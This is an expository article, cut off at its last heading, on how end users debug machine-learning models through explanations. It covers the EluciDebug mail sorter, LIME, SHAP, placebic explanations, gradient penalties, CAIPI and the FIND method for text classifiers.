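# Explanation-based debugging by end users, and explanations that carry no usable information

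## What is explanation-based debugging by end users?

In explanation-based debugging, a person corrects a machine-learning model by examining the reasons behind its predictions and giving feedback that changes the model. That person may be a developer, but much of the research concerns *end users*, who use a machine-learning system but did not build it and have no training in machine learning. The subject draws on explainable AI, which produces explanations of what models do, and on interactive machine learning, which lets people steer a model while it learns.

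Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) describe a typical case in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*. Alice keeps mail folders for her project group, for an office sports pool and for the colleagues she works with most, and she wants her mail program to sort messages into them. A message from her colleague Bob should go to "sports" if it mentions hockey, to "project" if it concerns their current work, and otherwise to a folder with his name on it. Suppose the program files Bob's note about Saturday's hockey match under "project", and Alice cannot program. She wants to know why the note went there and to have the next one go to "sports".

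### A bug without a faulty line of code

The part of the program that picks the folder is a trained model. A trained model is a rule for turning inputs into outputs, and an algorithm works out the rule from examples. In a simple mail sorter, the algorithm counts how often each word occurs in the messages Alice has already filed in each folder and turns the counts into weights. For a new message, the model combines the weights of the message's words for each folder and picks the folder with the highest result. Nobody typed an instruction about Bob or hockey. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010), in *Explanatory Debugging*, call such a model a machine-learned program and point out that it has no source code where its owner could look up the logic.

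The weights can still be wrong for Alice's purposes. If Bob has written to her almost only about work, his name counts heavily towards "project", and one or two words about hockey may not outweigh it. His message can then end up in the wrong folder even though the algorithm counted correctly.

Whether this counts as a bug depends partly on convention. Some researchers use the word only for implementation errors, as in ordinary software, and others only for test errors that are especially damaging or hard to explain. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) use a wider definition from Adebayo and colleagues in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, a survey of work on models that process text. They define a *model bug* as any contamination of the learning or prediction process that makes the model predict wrongly or learn associations that lead to errors. This includes wrong labels in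 the training data and reliance on a *spurious cue*, an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to the task.

Bob's name is a mild case, since the sender of a message does reveal something about its topic. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a clearer one. Their classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. Its 94% accuracy on posts kept out of training hid its reliance on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts were in the atheism group.

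The specialist who wrote the learning algorithm cannot repair Alice's model, because every user's mail produces a different model and only Alice knows where her mail belongs. Kulesza and colleagues conclude that only the end user can judge the result. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2011), in *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification*, add that such software never returns to a programmer once it has started adapting to its user.

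The argument is strongest for models that learn from one person's data. When many people share a model, its developers can inspect it themselves and consult experts, such as doctors for a model that sorts medical records. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni think it safer to leave feedback to developers and experts where possible, because users may lose trust in a buggy model when they see its explanations. But they acknowledge that some bugs require feedback from end users.

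Ordinary mail programs give that user few ways to correct them. According to Google's *gmail spam and authentication*, people correct Gmail's spam filter by marking the messages it missed. Kulesza and colleagues compare this feedback to scolding, because the user can tell the program that it was wrong but not why. If Alice drags Bob's note into "sports", the model gains one correctly labelled example, from which it may learn that messages about hockey belong there or that messages from Bob do. More examples would eventually settle the matter, but Alice may not have enough of them before the hockey season ends.

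### The debugging loop

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni define explanation-based human debugging as fixing or mitigating bugs in a trained model using feedback that people give in response to explanations of the model. The system shows an explanation, a person inspects it and gives feedback, and the system uses the feedback to update the model. These steps can run once or many times.

Between seeing an explanation and responding to it, the user has to build what Kulesza and colleagues call a *mental model*, an internal picture of the system that lets a person predict what it will do. If the program shows Alice that Bob's name outweighed everything else in the note, she can infer that his next message about hockey will be missorted too, and that she needs to change how the program treats the name. If her mental model is wrong, her corrections may make the sorting worse.

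The update can take several forms. Alice might turn down the weight of Bob's name, if the model is simple enough for the program to show her its weights. The program could instead delete the name from the stored messages and retrain the model, or add a constraint to the training so that the new model relies less on the name. With their newsgroup posts, Ribeiro and colleagues showed crowdworkers explanations of ten predictions, had them mark the words that should not matter, deleted those words from the data and retrained the model. The model did better on new text after each of three rounds.

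In 2010 Kulesza and colleagues proposed a version of this loop for end users, called *explanatory debugging*. The system explains its predictions, the user corrects the explanation, and the correction changes the model. They later built it into a mail-sorting prototype called EluciDebug.

### What an explanation can look like

Most of the explanations below are local, meaning that they explain a single prediction, while a global explanation describes the model as a whole. An explanation of either kind is *faithful* if it reflects how the model actually reached its output, which it may not. Bob's note can serve as the example for all of these explanations.

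A *feature attribution* scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many copies of the note with random words missing, runs the model on every copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Copies closer to the original count more in the fit. The linear model's weights are the scores given as the explanation, and they describe the original model's behaviour only for inputs close to this note.

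A word's effect often depends on which other words are present. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents a method called SHAP, which averages the effect over all combinations of features. Suppose the model puts the probability of "project" at 30% with neither "Bob" nor "hockey", 70% with "Bob" alone, 10% with "hockey" alone and 60% with both. Adding "Bob" raises the probability by 40 points if it comes first and by 50 if "hockey" is already there, so "Bob" gets the average, 45. The same calculation gives "hockey" a score of −15. The two scores add up to 30, the number of points by which the probability rises when both words are added.

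Explanations can also be rules. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) looks for conditions under which the model gives the same prediction for at least 95% of altered versions of the input. One such rule is that if a message contains "Bob" and "schedule", the model almost always answers "project", whatever the other words are. Unlike a list of word scores, a rule makes clear when it applies. For example, LIME can give "not" a positive score in a film review that contains "not bad", and a reader might wrongly conclude that "not" also counts as positive in "not good".

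In many neural networks, numbers called *attention weights* set how much each part of the input contributes to a later computation. A program can display them by shading the words of Bob's note, and a darkly shaded "Bob" looks like a reason for the prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that in one common type of network, very different weights could often yield practically the same prediction. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) recounts the reply from defenders of attention that it provides one explanation and doesn't have to provide the only one.

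An *example-based explanation* shows Alice other messages, such as the earlier ones most similar to Bob's note or a typical "project" message (a prototype). She then has to work out what the messages have in common, which could be the sender, the topic or a turn of phrase. In an experiment by Stumpf and colleagues, cited by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, people found similar examples harder to understand than keywords or rules.

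A *counterfactual explanation* is a changed version of the input that would have received a different output. For example, if the same note had come from Carol, it would have gone to "sports". The smaller the change, the more precisely it identifies what led to the original decision.

If a language model does the sorting, it can also produce a *self-explanation*, its own text about why it gave an answer. The text may come before the answer, as step-by-step reasoning (a *chain of thought*), or after it (*post hoc*). For Bob's note, the model might write, "Bob is on the project team and the message mentions a schedule." The model generates this sentence in the same way as any other, so it can be plausible even if the sender and the schedule did not determine where the note was sorted.

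### Understanding, control and satisfaction

With a good explanation, Alice could predict where Bob's next message will go, notice that the model relies on something it should ignore, and correct the model. She can have one of these abilities without the others. She might predict that everything from Bob ends up in "project" and see nothing odd in it, or she might spot the fault but have no control except a menu for moving messages. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, make a similar distinction between understanding a model and having control over it. Each ability also needs its own test. To test prediction, researchers ask people to guess a model's outputs on new inputs.

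Explanations can raise or lower users' trust and satisfaction. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report studies in which more detailed explanations led users to agree with wrong predictions, and others in which explanations of a poor model lowered trust by exposing its weaknesses. A user who loses trust in a poor model has learned something true about it, even though the result looks bad on a questionnaire. In the work they survey, people were most frustrated when they saw explanations and had no way to respond.

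Ratings also depend on how an explanation is displayed. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), a study with biomedical documents, people did not find attention weights particularly helpful overall, but their opinion varied with the display. They preferred shaded text to bars, even though bars show the values more precisely.

### An empty reason and a useful one

Suppose Alice asks her mail program why Bob's note is in "project" and gets the explanation "Filed here because the algorithm found it the best match." This is presumably true, but Alice already knew that the program files each message where its algorithm finds the best match, and she would have read the same words if the note had gone to "sports". She can't use the explanation to predict anything or to find something to correct.

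Now suppose she reads: "Filed here mainly because the sender is Bob. Most of his earlier messages are in this folder. The word 'hockey' had little effect, because few messages in 'sports' contain it." She can expect Bob's next hockey message to land in "project" too, and a hockey message from someone who never writes about work to have a better chance of reaching "sports". She can see that the sender counts for too much, and she knows she could try lowering the weight of Bob's name or telling the program that "hockey" matters for "sports". An explanation is *informative* in this sense if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs more than the prediction alone does.

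Psychologists call an explanation *placebic* when it has the form of a reason but contains no information the recipient did not already have. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, wrote placebic explanations for a mock diet app, which told people that its recommended meal would bring the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". People do not reliably rate such explanations lower than informative ones. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, gave people either empty or informative explanations while they practised choosing the best age to claim a US state pension. The group given informative explanations made smaller errors on a later test, but both groups were equally satisfied.

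The explanations in real mail programs fall somewhere in between. Czajka (2012), in *Learn why a message ended up in your spam folder*, announced that Gmail would show a brief reason above every spam message. Engadget's *Google adds spam explanation to Gmail, steers clear of enlightenment* (2012) complained that the reasons generally offered no real insight. More than a decade later, Spam Resource's *Gmail* (2025) listed nine reasons from one month of spam. One was that the message resembled others "identified as spam in the past", which doesn't explain how it resembled them. Another, "previous messages from example.com were marked as spam", names the sender, so the user knows what to expect of the next message from the same address.

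A specific explanation must also be true to be useful. One reader commented that newsletters had begun arriving in spam with the reason "You reported this message as spam", though the reader had never reported them. The reader guessed that Gmail had reacted to the newsletters going unopened for a while. Anyone who believed the stated reason would have looked for a report that did not exist.

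## How do users correct a simple classifier through its explanations?

Users can read the reasons Gmail prints above spam, but they can't edit them. In *Fixing the Program My Computer Learned*, Kulesza, Wong and colleagues (2009) built a mail program whose explanations users could edit. They took the idea from the Whyline, a tool that lets programmers select something a program has done, ask why, and see the code responsible. A learned mail sorter has no such code, so they used the explanation instead. The program showed the words the model relied on and how much each one counted, and users could change the model by editing this display.

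### Too many words to choose from

Users of this prototype could ask nine questions, such as "Why won't this message be filed to Systems?" The program answered some of them by drawing a bar for every word in its vocabulary, between "Required" at the top and "Forbidden" at the bottom. The higher the bar, the more likely a message in that folder was to contain the word. Suppose a user saw that "please" counted equally towards two folders, Systems and Resumes, and knew that the systems group rarely wrote "please". She could drag the Systems bar down. The program then recalculated its predictions for the whole inbox and highlighted the ones that had changed.

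Eleven pairs of students without a computer science background spent 40 minutes sorting public emails from the energy company Enron. Five folders held 20 messages each, and 50 more were in the inbox. The model learned nothing from messages that people dragged into a folder, which encouraged them to use the bars instead. The researchers recorded each pair's conversation and counted the moments when they got stuck. The longer 2011 paper by Kulesza and colleagues reports an average of 29 such moments per session, nearly twice the number of messages that the pairs filed.

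The largest group of difficulties, 40%, concerned which word to change. One pair considered "working", "scheduling" and "scientist" in turn and rejected each because it could just as well belong in another folder. The model used about 6,000 words according to the 2011 account (16,000 according to the 2009 paper), and changing most of them had little or no effect on where a message went. Only 12% of the difficulties concerned which way or how far to drag a bar, and 3% came from surprise at the program's response.

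Another 28% of the difficulties concerned side effects. A change meant for one message could move many others, and people struggled to tell whether the new arrangement was better. Those who worked on one folder at a time ran into what the researchers call the popularity effect. Once a folder held many more messages than the rest, the model represented that folder well and the others very narrowly, so it sent almost everything to the big folder. A sensible correction to a small folder could make this worse.

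When the students said what would have helped, 42% of their requests were for specific advice on how to fix the program: which words to change, by how much, and what would happen afterwards. The prototype's written answers had the same fault as Gmail's reasons. They described in general terms how the program classified messages and barely changed from one message to the next. One student said, "It says the same thing about word importance."

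It is unknown whether the students' corrections improved the sorting, because they were filing strangers' mail and there was no agreed right answer. The students gave their own success a median rating of three out of five.

### Corrections that made the model worse

Kulesza and colleagues named explanatory debugging in a 2010 paper that used a task with clearer answers. Social scientists often label ("code") each segment of an interview transcript, for instance as a moment when the speaker is looking for information. A model could do the labelling, but a typical study has too few transcripts to train one well.

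The researchers first studied what people believed such a model did. They gave nine students transcripts that a computer had supposedly labelled. A researcher had actually labelled them, with 30% of the labels changed at random. Almost all the students assumed that the computer looked for single keywords, and none thought that the absence of a word could count. After reading explanations of the labels, seven of the nine mentioned relationships between segments and five mentioned probabilities. They had revised their mental models, but they still expected the strongest keyword to determine the label every time, as if a probability were a fixed rule.

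A later prototype, AutoCoder, listed the features that most influenced each label and let users delete a feature or highlight words that should have counted. Seventy-four people each tried two of its four versions. The basic version had only these functions and a mark beside each prediction that had just changed. The second added more information about the model's logic, including statements that a word's absence had influenced a prediction. The third instead added information about the model's output: a pie chart of its confidence in each label and a bar comparing how often the user and the model applied each label. The fourth included everything in the other three.

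To measure the value of the corrections, the researchers compared a model that learned only from the labels people changed with one that also used their explanations. They scored both models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of items assigned to a category that belong there) with recall (the share of items belonging to a category that the model finds). The explanations helped significantly only in the third version, where they raised F1 by 18% on average, though the effect on individual models ranged from a loss of 33% to a gain of 204%. In the other three versions, many corrections did more harm than good.

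The extra information about logic seems to have been of little use to people who could not see its consequences. Many found the statements about absent words confusing. Kulesza and colleagues caution that the result may be due as much to the design of their charts as to the kind of information in them. The charts also had unintended effects. Some people used the pie chart to decide on labels they were unsure of, so the model was partly learning from its own output. Another participant felt driven "to teach the computer to be equal" and favoured some labels to even out the bars.

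Later work by the same group gave firmer evidence that ordinary users can supply useful corrections about words. In *End-user feature labeling* (Wong, Oberst and colleagues, 2011), people pointed out which words mattered for a category instead of labelling more documents. According to Kulesza and colleagues, this produced significantly more accurate results than labelling documents did.

### How much should an explanation tell?

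If poor corrections come from poor mental models, teaching people how the system works should help. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) tested this with an internet radio station called AuPair. Listeners could tell the station that a song was too mellow or ask it to prefer garage rock. All 62 participants had a 15-minute introduction to the controls, and about half had another 15 minutes on how the system chose songs, including how it judged two artists to be similar. All the participants then used AuPair at home for five days.

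Six questions tested their mental models. Each described a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles, and asked which of four actions would best achieve it. The score gave more weight to answers people were confident about, whether right or wrong. The group with the extra lesson scored higher immediately and was still ahead five days later. Neither group's average score changed significantly over those five days, but the people without the lesson became more confident that they understood the system. Their confidence rose from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, almost exactly the level of the group with the lesson.

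The benefits of a better mental model were harder to find. People's final mental model scores did not predict how satisfied they were with the music or whether they thought adjusting the station had been worth the effort. Improvement in the score over the five days did predict whether they thought the effort was worthwhile, but it explained only about 7% of the variation between people. In 2015 Kulesza and colleagues cited this study for a correlation between how good a user's mental model was and how well they could control the system. That overstates the finding somewhat, because the correlation was with improvement in the score, and the study judged control largely by people's own opinion of the result.

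A human instructor gave the AuPair lesson, but a program that explains itself has less time and attention to work with, so its designer must decide what to leave out. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, distinguished two ways of simplifying an explanation. An explanation is *sound* to the extent that everything in it is true of the system ("nothing but the truth"), and *complete* to the extent that it covers all of the system ("the whole truth"). Suppose a mail sorter weighs ten words. A program that shows three of the weights correctly gives a sound but incomplete explanation. If it instead shows a simple rule that the model does not use, the explanation is unsound.

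Seventeen people listened to songs from another recommender while reading explanations on paper. This recommender found 15 listeners with similar taste, picked out the artists they liked, and then had 100 decision trees vote on each song. A decision tree is a series of tests, here on properties such as loudness and tempo. The soundest explanations showed a sample of the real trees, and the least sound replaced them all with one test on one property. The most complete explanations included all 15 listeners and a diagram of the whole process, while the least complete showed five listeners and no diagram.

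Three of the four best mental models belonged to people whose explanations were both the soundest and the most complete. The researchers had expected moderate soundness and completeness to work best, but most people in that group were near the bottom. Explanations that were sound but incomplete also did badly. Readers pored over the trees, asked for more details and often missed how the system had picked the artists. Explanations that were complete but unsound led to fairly good mental models, and readers thought they were worth the effort but didn't trust them. One reader complained, "It says loudness again," and could not see why nothing else ever mattered, when the real trees did use more than loudness.

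With four or five people in each group, these results can only be suggestive. They count against the assumption that ordinary users need short, simplified explanations. They also show how hard it is to convey what a system leaves out. Everyone had a full list of the properties the recommender used, but everyone at some point thought it had information that it did not, such as the tone of the singer's voice.

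### The principles of EluciDebug

EluciDebug, the mail sorter that Kulesza and colleagues presented in 2015, draws on all of these studies. It looks like a mail program with folders and sorts messages into two topics. Its design follows seven principles, three for the explanations and four for the corrections.

| Principle | What it requires | What EluciDebug does |
|---|---|---|
| Be sound | Everything in the explanation is true of the model | Shows the quantities from which the model computes its prediction |
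| Be complete | The explanation omits nothing the model uses | Lists every word the model knows, and shows the effect of folder size |
| Don't overwhelm | A user can take the explanation in | Starts with a model of only ten words |
| Be actionable | The user can correct the explanation itself | Lets users add words, remove them and drag their bars |
| Be reversible | The user can take back a harmful correction | Provides an undo button without a limit |
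| Always honour feedback | A correction takes effect and keeps its effect | Preserves the user's adjustment as new messages arrive |
| Show incremental changes | The user sees even small effects of a correction | Marks every rise or fall in confidence with an arrow, and changed predictions in grey |

A complete explanation of a model that uses thousands of words would be long, and showing only the ten most important words would leave it incomplete. Kulesza and colleagues shrank the model so that its explanations could be both short and complete. EluciDebug starts with the ten words that best separate the two topics in the training messages, by a statistical measure called information gain, and its model ignores all other words until the user adds them. In the researchers' tests, models with up to 50 words did no better than those with ten.

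This also eased the two main difficulties of the Enron study. Users have far fewer words to search through, ten instead of 6,000, and the arrows show how each correction affected the other messages. As users type a new word, they can see how many messages contain it before adding it.

### What happens when a user drags a bar

EluciDebug's model is a multinomial naive Bayes classifier, a standard method for sorting text. For each class *c* (here, a folder) it estimates the probability that a message *d* belongs there:

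Pr(c | d) = Pr(c) × Pr(d | c) / Pr(d)

Pr(c) is the class prior, the share of the training messages that are in the folder. If the hockey folder holds half of them, its prior is ½. Pr(d) is the same for every folder, so it has no influence on which folder wins. That leaves Pr(d | c), the probability of finding these words in a message of that class. The model gets it by multiplying the probabilities of the individual words:

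Pr(d | c) = product of Pr(w | c) over all the words in the message

The method is called naive because it treats each word as separate evidence, regardless of the words around it. A word enters the product once for each time it occurs, so absent words have no effect and EluciDebug did not have to explain them. The Enron prototype had used a different form of naive Bayes in which absent words did count.

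The probability of a single word comes from counting:

Pr(w | c) = (p + F) / (sum of p + sum of F)

Here *F* is the number of times the word occurs in the training messages of the class, and the sums run over all the words the model knows. The virtual count *p*, normally 1, is added as if the word had occurred that many more times. Without it, a word that never occurred in a class would have probability zero, and a single such word in a message would rule the class out.

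Suppose the model's vocabulary has ten words, which occur 50 times in total in the hockey messages and 50 times in the baseball messages. "Stanley", as in hockey's Stanley Cup, occurs three times in hockey and never in baseball. With every *p* at 1, the probability of "stanley" is (1 + 3)/(10 + 50) = 4/60 for hockey and (1 + 0)/(10 + 50) = 1/60 for baseball. The ratio is 4, so each "stanley" in a new message multiplies the odds of hockey over baseball by 4. EluciDebug shows this ratio in a word cloud, where words with larger ratios are bigger and each word's colour indicates the folder it favours.

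A user who thinks "stanley" should count for more drags its hockey bar up, and the program converts the new height into a larger *p*. If *p* rises from 1 to 5, the probability for hockey becomes (5 + 3)/(14 + 50) = 8/64 and the probability for baseball stays at 1/60, so the ratio between them is now 7.5.

This can be enough to move a message. Suppose a message contains "stanley" and "pitcher". "Pitcher" occurred four times in baseball and never in hockey, which gives a ratio of 5 in favour of baseball. If the folders are the same size, the odds of hockey before the correction are 4 to 5, a probability of 44%. After the correction they are about 7 to 5, or 58%, and the message moves to the hockey folder. The odds are a little lower than 7.5 to 5 because the larger total in the hockey formula makes every other word slightly less probable there. If the baseball folder held twice as many messages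 and the word probabilities were the same, the prior would halve the odds and the message would stay in baseball.

If the virtual count were fixed, Alice's correction would weaken as she labelled more messages, because four extra occurrences matter a lot when there are three real ones but hardly at all when there are 300. EluciDebug therefore recalculates *p* to keep it in proportion to *F*. If the hockey counts in the example double, to six occurrences of "stanley" among 100, then *p* becomes 10 and the sum of *p* becomes 28. The probability is 16/128, the same as 8/64. Mistaken corrections also persist, which makes the undo button more necessary.

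### Why honest explanations are easy here

In EluciDebug, each occurrence of "stanley" multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever else the message contains, whereas the effect of "Bob" in the SHAP example depended on whether "hockey" was also in the note. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the log odds are the sum of a fixed contribution from each word occurrence and one from the folder sizes. Unlike LIME's approximation, a chart of these contributions describes the model exactly, and a user who has read it can work out how the model will classify a new message.

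Kulesza and colleagues note that other additive classifiers, such as logistic regression and linear support vector machines, can have similar charts, though correlated words make them harder to interpret. Neural networks are much harder to explain. The model must also be small. The chart of an additive model with thousands of words is just as accurate, but the Enron students could not navigate it.

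A simple classifier also limits what a user can express. The students in the 2010 study justified labels more often with combinations of words than with single words. For example, "why does" is a good sign that someone is looking for information. AutoCoder accepted such combinations, but EluciDebug weighs single words, so Alice could tell it that "hockey" matters for the sports folder but not that it matters only in messages from Bob.

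### Thirty minutes of hockey and baseball

To test EluciDebug, Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people with no more programming experience than an introductory course. Forty used the full prototype. The other 37, the control group, used a version without explanations or word controls and could only label messages. Both groups started with five messages about hockey, five about baseball and 1,185 unlabelled ones. They had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

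On average, people with the full version added 34.5 words, removed 8.2 and adjusted the importance of words 18.3 times. They removed more than seven of the ten words the model had started with. They also labelled 47 messages, compared with 182 in the control group.

People with the full version built more accurate models, with an average F1 of 0.85 compared with 0.77 in the control group. Each of their actions improved F1 by an average of 0.34 percentage points, compared with 0.16 in the control group. These per-action gains don't account for effort, though. In the same half hour, the control group performed about 182 actions and the other group about 108, presumably because correcting a word took longer than adding a label. Still, people with the full version did not report a heavier workload, and they rated their program as slightly more helpful (4.8 against 4.3 out of 6).

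Afterwards, everyone took a test of their mental models. They saw three short messages about swimming and tennis, presented as a model's entire training set, and had to say how the model would classify twelve new messages and why. A researcher who did not know which group each person was in graded only the reasons. The average score was 15.8 out of 24 for people who had used the full version, 52% higher than the control group's 10.4.

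| What decided the prediction | Maximum | Control group | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word with an obvious link to the topic | 8 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| A word with no obvious link to the topic | 8 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| The number of messages in each folder | 8 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

Most of the difference comes from words with no obvious link to the topic. An explanation ought to help with these, since common sense will not reveal that a model relies on an irrelevant word. But the group that had used the full version could also see a chart of important words during the test. Their score shows that they could read such a chart and apply it to a new model, and is weaker evidence of what they had learned about the model they had just spent half an hour correcting.

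Neither group understood the role of folder size. Every explanation in EluciDebug showed it under its own heading, but most people with the full version failed every question about it. Although the explanation was sound and complete, they had either overlooked that part or not understood it.

Kulesza and colleagues also found that people with better mental models built more accurate classifiers, but the correlation was modest (0.28), and they calculated it over both groups together. The group with the full version did better on both measures, so some correlation would appear even if understanding made no difference within either group. Because the control group lacked both the explanations and the word controls, the experiment cannot show whether people made better corrections because they understood the model, or whether anyone who knows a little about hockey can improve a classifier by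 typing in hockey words.

### When labels do better

EluciDebug's advantage depended on the small model. The researchers later retrained each participant's classifier on all the words in the messages that person had labelled. The control group's classifiers then reached an F1 of 0.94, and the EluciDebug group's reached 0.87. This retraining used only the labels, not the corrections to words, and the control group had supplied almost four times as many labels.

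Nobody had corrected the best classifiers in the experiment through an explanation, and these classifiers used far too many words for anyone to inspect. Limiting the model to a few words made a complete explanation possible, but it reduced accuracy when there were plenty of labelled messages.

The control group never did better for the same number of actions, though, with either set of words. Labeling gave better results overall because people could label so many messages in half an hour, and they had more than a thousand that were easy to tell apart. Alice has only a few notes from Bob, so she can't provide nearly as many labels.

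Kulesza and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of feedback when labelling is quick, but their participants did not do this unprompted. Three people with the full version labelled no messages, while everyone in the control group labelled at least 56, more than the average for the full-version group. The researchers think the word controls drew people away from labelling, and that a program offering both may have to remind users that labels are useful too.

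## Can users correct neural networks and language models this way?

EluciDebug could give Alice a bar for "hockey" because its model kept one number for each word in each folder and used it the same way in every message. A neural network has no such number. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) trained a small network on newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism. Each of its 5,000 word inputs has 50 weights, one for each unit in a first layer of hidden units (intermediate values). These feed 30 more hidden units, which feed the output. The effect of each weight depends on the rest of the message, because a hidden unit passes on its total only if the total is above zero. If a network like this sorted Alice's messages, raising all 50 weights for "hockey" might push one message towards "sports" and another away from it. Many larger text models first turn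 each word into a list of hundreds of numbers, then use the same weights to process every word.

Programs such as LIME can still draw a bar showing how much the word "hockey" influenced one prediction, but dragging that bar would not correspond to any particular change in the model. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to turn a user's objection into something a network can learn from.

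### Penalising the wrong reason

Ross and colleagues let a person mark the parts of an input that should not matter, and then train the model to be less sensitive to them. They measure sensitivity by the *input gradient*, the rate at which the output changes when one input value changes slightly. Training a network means adjusting its weights to make a number called the loss as small as possible, and their loss has three parts:

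L = answers + λ₁ × reasons + λ₂ × weights

answers = − sum over n and k of y(n,k) × log ŷ(n,k)

reasons = sum over n and d of ( A(n,d) × ∂/∂x(n,d) [sum over k of log ŷ(n,k)] )²

weights = sum of the squares of all the model's weights

Here *n* runs over the training examples, *k* over the classes and *d* over the input features. The label y(n,k) is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ(n,k) is the probability the model gives to class *k*. The first part is therefore large when the model gives the correct class a low probability. A(n,d) is 1 if the person marked feature *d* of example *n* as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise, so the second part adds up the squared gradients of only the marked features. The third part is a standard penalty on large weights, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts.

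Suppose Alice marks "Bob" in his note about hockey. As long as the model's output for that note depends on the name, the second part of the loss is positive, and training can reduce it by making the model less sensitive to the name there. She can leave "Bob" unmarked in a message about lunch that belongs in his folder. EluciDebug users could not treat the same word differently in different messages.

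To test the method, the researchers put a small grey square in a corner of each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images, compared with 96% for the same network on ordinary digits. When they trained it again with the squares marked as irrelevant, its test accuracy rose to the level for ordinary digits.

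The researchers, rather than users, supplied those marks, and they knew where the squares were because they had added them. In another experiment, with small coloured images, they had to mark about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, to make the network switch from one rule to another. Fifty were enough if every training batch included marked images, and a patient person could mark that many.

An end user would find it harder to set λ₁. Developers usually choose such a value by checking accuracy on data held out from training. If the held-out data contain the same spurious cue, this check favours a model that uses the cue. Ross and colleagues recommend making the first two parts of the loss roughly equal in size instead. They also point out that people can't easily mark features that mean nothing on their own, such as single pixels or the numbers that stand for a word.

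### Counterexamples

CAIPI, the method in Teso and Kersting's *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), turns the user's corrections into extra training data, so it works with any kind of model. It picks a message that would be informative to label, predicts its folder and shows a LIME explanation. If the folder is wrong, the user gives the right one. If the folder is right but the explanation is wrong, the user lists the words that should not have counted.

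Suppose CAIPI correctly files a message under "project", but mainly because it is from Bob. Alice crosses out "Bob". The program then adds several copies of the message to the training data, all labelled "project", with other names in place of Bob's. Because the name now varies while the label stays the same, the name is a less useful clue to the label.

The effect is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If two copies of an input differ only in one feature, which is 0 in one and 1 in the other, their scores differ by exactly that feature's weight. If the classifier has to give both copies the same score, the weight must be zero. In practice, the copies only push the weight toward zero.

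Teso and Kersting tried this on pictures of clothing with the same kind of misleading squares. Accuracy on the test images was 48% without corrections. Adding one altered copy of each training image raised it to 82%, and adding more copies raised it above the 85% achieved with the gradient penalty.

In these tests, a program simulated the user and found every irrelevant part of every explanation. Teso and Kersting acknowledge that corrections from real users, especially non-experts, may be incomplete or wrong, and suggest giving the altered copies less weight in that case. Even perfect corrections had little effect on one of their classifiers, which was poorly suited to rules that depend on only a few pixels.

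Their only experiment with people involved no corrections, so it did not test whether users could repair a system. Seventeen students watched a system learn a simple rule about black-and-white images. Without explanations, 35% believed it had learned the right rule. The share was 65% when the explanations came to highlight the right pixels and 12% when they never did. The predictions were identical in all three cases, so the students were using the explanations to judge the system.

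### Switching off what the network has learned

Lay people did supply the corrections for Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*. Their text classifiers were convolutional networks, which contain small detectors that respond to particular short phrases. Each network had 30 detectors, and its last layer combined their outputs:

p = softmax(W f + b)

The list *f* holds the 30 outputs, *W* holds one weight for each detector and class, *b* is a constant for each class, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. This last layer works much like EluciDebug's model, with detectors in place of words. A person who knows what a detector responds to can judge whether its weights make sense.

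FIND shows each detector as a cloud of the phrases that activate it most. Ten crowdworkers looked at each cloud and said which class it fitted, if any. If the majority's answer differed from the class that the detector's weights favoured, the program switched the detector off:

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q) f + b)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. *Q* contains ones, except for a column of zeros for each disabled detector. The program then retrained the last layer and left the detectors unchanged.

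The workers only had to recognise what the phrases were about, and the program compared their answers with the weights. This didn't require them to understand the model or know what it did with the phrases.

On the newsgroup posts, the users' votes disabled about 14 of the 30 detectors. F1 on similar posts fell slightly, from 0.853 to 0.828, but on web pages about the same two subjects it rose from 0.731 to 0.799. The network had been using the names of frequent posters as signs of atheism, which did not help on other websites.

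After the votes, gender bias fell in one network but rose in another. The first network classified people as surgeons or nurses from short biographies, and it had often misclassified female surgeons and male nurses. A measure of how unevenly one type of error affected men and women dropped from 0.250 to 0.163, and the same measure for the other type dropped from 0.338 to 0.149. The second network detected abusive language, and the votes increased its bias. Many of its detectors responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and the workers reasonably judged these phrases relevant to abuse. One annotator then disabled every detector that involved gender words, 18 of the 30 on average. This reduced three of the four bias measures, left the fourth about the same, and lowered F1 by 4% on one dataset and 1% on another.

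Methods that can only switch a detector on or off have trouble with detectors that mix a good reason with a bad one. Large models are also a problem because they have so many features to review. BERT-base, a language model from 2018, has 768 features before its last layer, so collecting ten opinions on each would take 7,680 answers. Of the 15 studies in the survey by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, only two tested corrections on pre-trained language models of this kind, and four used simulated feedback instead of people.

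### Corrections that only look like improvements

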